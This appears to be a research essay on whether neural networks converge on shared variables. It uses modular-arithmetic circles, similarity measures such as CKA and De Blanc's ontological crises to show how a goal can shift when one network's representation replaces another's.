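Convergence matters for any goal defined in one model's concepts. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the motion of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, so its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and suggests a way to translate the goal. If U scores the states of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one or a mixture of several, the new score of a state s is U(φ(s)). De Blanc chooses φ so that each model predicts the other's behaviour and sensor readings as closely as possible. In one example, an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of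 a corridor learns that the corridor has five positions instead of four. A computer search for φ matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. If ontologies converge, φ should be easy to find each time a new model replaces an old one. If they do not, a wrong map could change the goal.

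### The argument from arithmetic

A critic of the convergence claim can point to modular arithmetic, where the variables a network uses depend on the seed. With p = 113, there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 frequencies. The critic can argue that convergence ought to be easiest here, because the task is tiny and the networks have the same design and training data and answer every question correctly.

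A defender of convergence can explain the different frequencies as relabelling, but not the different group representations that networks learn for the permutations of five objects. A network's answers also don't show which variables it has. A large model has to solve thousands of small problems like this. If training picks the solution to each one arbitrarily, two models could agree on every answer and differ in most of their variables.

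The arithmetic results are consistent with the view of Huh and colleagues, who expect convergence only in systems that do many things well and allow that special-purpose systems may take shortcuts. Modular addition leaves a network free to use different frequencies, but a second task could remove that freedom. If the network also had to classify whether two numbers are next to each other on the clock face, multiplying all the numbers by 3 would still preserve addition, but neighbours would end up three apart. The frequencies would no longer be interchangeable, and training might favour the same ones every time.

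If this defence excludes results from narrow tasks as evidence against the hypothesis, it must also exclude them as evidence for it. That is a drawback, because narrow tasks are the only ones for which researchers know all the alternatives.

### Shared variables and shared processing

The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms has limited bearing on whether learned ontologies converge. Both algorithms start from the same circular embeddings and, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out, differ only in how they transform them afterwards. The convergence hypotheses are about representations such as these embeddings, so they could be true even if Zhong and colleagues are right that the algorithms differ.

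Variables can't be perfectly separated from processing, because intermediate results are variables too. Halfway through the calculation, the pizza's midpoint holds information about the distance between a and b, but the clock's sum of angles at the same stage does not. Still, this is a small difference between networks that represent the inputs and the answer in the same way.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that their results, which include finding a disc in the supposed clock network, restore the possibility that the universality hypothesis is true. This claim is appropriately modest, because removing a counterexample to the hypothesis is not evidence for it. Treating the disc as a projection of the torus cannot reconcile networks that use different frequencies, because no linear projection turns one frequency's circle into another's. The choice of frequencies and group representations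 is therefore the more serious problem for convergence.

### Information that the toy task lacks

Wentworth's hypothesis concerns information that shows up in many places. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The movement of a single hair has no effect that the mouse could predict, but the cat's position and direction affect almost everything the mouse sees and hears. An animal with different goals would also need to track the cat's position and direction.

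In modular addition, by contrast, knowing one of the three numbers a, b and their sum mod p gives no information about either of the others, because every combination of any two occurs equally often over all pairs (a, b). If p = 11 and a = 2, the sum is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. Only a and b together give information about the sum. Information theorists call such information synergistic, the opposite of redundant.

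The theorem of Huh and colleagues also makes no prediction about arithmetic. Every pair of numbers occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts, so the fraction in their formula is always 1 and its logarithm is 0. The statistics that are supposed to drive convergence therefore do not make 3 more similar to 4 than to 9. Neither hypothesis predicts which circle a network will use, so networks that use different circles do not refute either one.

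This is the strongest reply to the critic, and the language models offer some support for it. People write numbers in decimal notation, which makes the last digit visible in the text and gives periods such as 10 and 100 a special status. All three models had circles with these periods. The environment therefore seems to have determined the periods, which depend on the seed in modular addition.

Even in a rich environment, retrained language models vary in which attention heads do what. These findings are mostly about circuits, so the models could still share the same variables. Comparing variables directly is harder, because two networks can hold the same information in forms that the usual measures fail to match.

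### Two circles for the same eleven numbers

Even if two networks learn different members of a family, knowing the family might be enough to translate between the networks. The smallest useful test has p = 11 and two networks with one circle each, the first at frequency 1 and the second at frequency 2. On the first circle, the neighbours of 3 are 2 and 4. The numbers on the second circle come in the order 0, 6, 1, 7, 2, 8, 3, 9, 4, 10, 5, so the neighbours of 3 are 8 and 9. Each number has its own point on each circle, so either circle is enough to identify it.

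The next table shows, for each network, how similar 3 is to the other numbers. The values are dot products, which here equal the cosine of the angle between two points.

| Number compared with 3 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 itself | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.42 | −0.65 |
| 0 or 6 | −0.14 | −0.96 |
| 7 or 10 | −0.65 | −0.14 |
| 8 or 9 | −0.96 | 0.84 |

The numbers least like 3 in the first network are the closest neighbours of 3 in the second. With two neighbours per number, the measure of Huh and colleagues gives the pair a score of 0, below the average of 0.2 expected for unrelated networks. Using more neighbours does not make the two networks look much more alike.

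| Neighbours counted | Score of the two circles | Average for unrelated networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Linear comparisons show no similarity between the two circles. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the eleven numbers, so linear CKA is exactly 0, and the best linear map from one circle to the other sends every number to the centre. Model stitching, a test that Huh and colleagues describe, would fail for the same reason. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted linear layer, and here the later layers would receive the same point whatever the input.

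The correction by Gröger and colleagues does not fix the comparison. Their method uses shuffled inputs to represent unrelated networks, and the second circle is the first with its numbers shuffled, so that 3 sits where 6 used to be and 4 where 8 used to be. The corrected scores for linear CKA and for two neighbours are therefore zero. These scores are accurate as measures of similarity, but the networks do share information. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which applies the hypothesis to networks that predict the effects of actions, relies on earlier work suggesting that coordinates differ between networks while distances stay consistent. In this example, the distances differ too.

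### Finding the translation

A translation does exist, and in one direction it is short. If a number has coordinates (x, y) on the first circle, its coordinates on the second are

$$(x^2-y^2,\ 2xy)$$

which doubles the angle. Going back is harder. Halving the angle leaves two possibilities, half a turn apart, so the translator has to multiply the angle by five and then take the mirror image. This works because 5 × 2 is 10, which is the same as −1 modulo 11. Written in terms of the coordinates, the formula has terms of degree five.

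Mapping the second circle back to the first is also more sensitive to noise. Neighboring numbers are 32.7° apart, so an error of more than half that lands closer to the wrong number. Mapping the first circle to the second turns a 4° error into 8°, which is harmless, but mapping back turns a 4° error into 20°.

Suppose a researcher does not know the formulas and has to fit a translation to the eleven examples. For the outward direction, a general quadratic formula on a circle has five adjustable parameters per coordinate, so five examples are enough to fit it and the other six can be used to test it. A general formula of degree five has eleven parameters per coordinate. Fitting it takes all eleven examples and leaves none for testing, so it is no better than a list of the answers.

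A researcher who knows the family, however, knows that both networks use circles and that, once the two points for 0 are lined up, the only possible translations multiply the angle by a whole number from 1 to 10. One more example determines the factor. If 3 lies at 98.2° on the first circle and at 196.4° on the second, the factor is 2, and the other nine numbers can be used to test the translation. The same approach works in reverse. Agreement on a family can therefore be enough for translation if someone knows the family and has at least one reliable example.

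The example is essential because all ten factors preserve sums, so the structure of addition cannot single one out. De Blanc requires the map between ontologies to depend on the structure of the two models and not on how their states are labelled. Here that requirement leaves ten equally good maps, and a goal about the number 3 could end up attached to any number except 0. The corridor does not have this problem because the agent's actions and sensor readings, which stay the same in both models, distinguish the left end from the right.

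The permutations of five objects show the same pattern. Chughtai and colleagues use the fact that the matrix entries of different irreducible group representations are uncorrelated. A linear comparison would therefore show no similarity between a network that uses only the standard matrices and one that uses only the standard matrices multiplied by the permutation's sign. Yet each set has a different matrix for each of the 120 permutations. Multiplying each matrix by its determinant (a single number calculated from its entries) converts either set into the other, because the determinant equals the permutation's sign.

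Nobody has a list of the family of algorithms for images and language, so a researcher has to search for translations without knowing what form they might take.

### Looking for one network's concept in another

Researchers often locate a concept in a network as a direction in its activations and then look for it in another network. Suppose the first network represents 3 by the direction at 98.2°, and the second uses that direction for 7. Rotating the second circle can align its 3 with the first network's, but the other ten numbers will then be in the wrong place, and a check that used only 3 would miss this.

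Concepts that cover several numbers are harder to carry over from one network to the other. On the first circle, 2, 3 and 4 lie side by side, so a linear probe, a simple classifier that makes a single straight cut, could detect the concept "2 to 4". On the second circle, 8 lies between 2 and 3, and 9 lies between 3 and 4. No straight cut can separate 2, 3 and 4 from the other numbers, so even a probe trained afresh on the second network would fail, though the information is still there. Two systems can therefore contain the same information and still differ in which groupings are easy to extract, which is a large part of what people mean by having different concepts.

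A goal can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a system's goal is to keep a number as close to 3 as possible, with closeness measured on the first circle. If 3 is not available, it chooses 2 or 4. An engineer then upgrades the system to the second network, keeping the target but using the new network's measure of closeness. The system still prefers 3, so a quick check finds nothing wrong. But its second choice is now 8 or 9, which the original goal ranked last. De Blanc's method would avoid this by translating the whole scoring rule, as long as the map was correct.

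Trained networks usually have more than one circle, so the contrast is less extreme. If two networks have the same number of equally strong circles, their linear CKA is the fraction of their frequencies that they share. Networks that use every frequency equally therefore have a CKA of 1. This fits Huh and colleagues' idea that larger models converge because they have enough capacity for the best solution, and He and colleagues' wide networks learned all the frequencies. But size alone does not guarantee convergence, since wide networks with a learned embedding often keep only a few frequencies.

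The example suggests another possible explanation for low similarity scores between larger models. When an image model and a language model share fewer than two of ten neighbours, one may lack information that the other has, or both may have it but arrange it differently. Neither similarity scores alone nor a linear probe can distinguish these cases. A flexible map might reveal information that a linear probe misses, but Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also match algorithms to networks that do not implement them.

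A more reliable procedure would start with the simplest kind of map and use more complicated ones only as needed, fitting each on some inputs and testing it on others. The researcher would then intervene on the second network. In the two-circle example, they would move its point for a from 3 to the position the map gives for 4 and check that the answer goes up by one for every b. A map that passes identifies a variable the second network uses, even if neighbouring points differ between the two networks.
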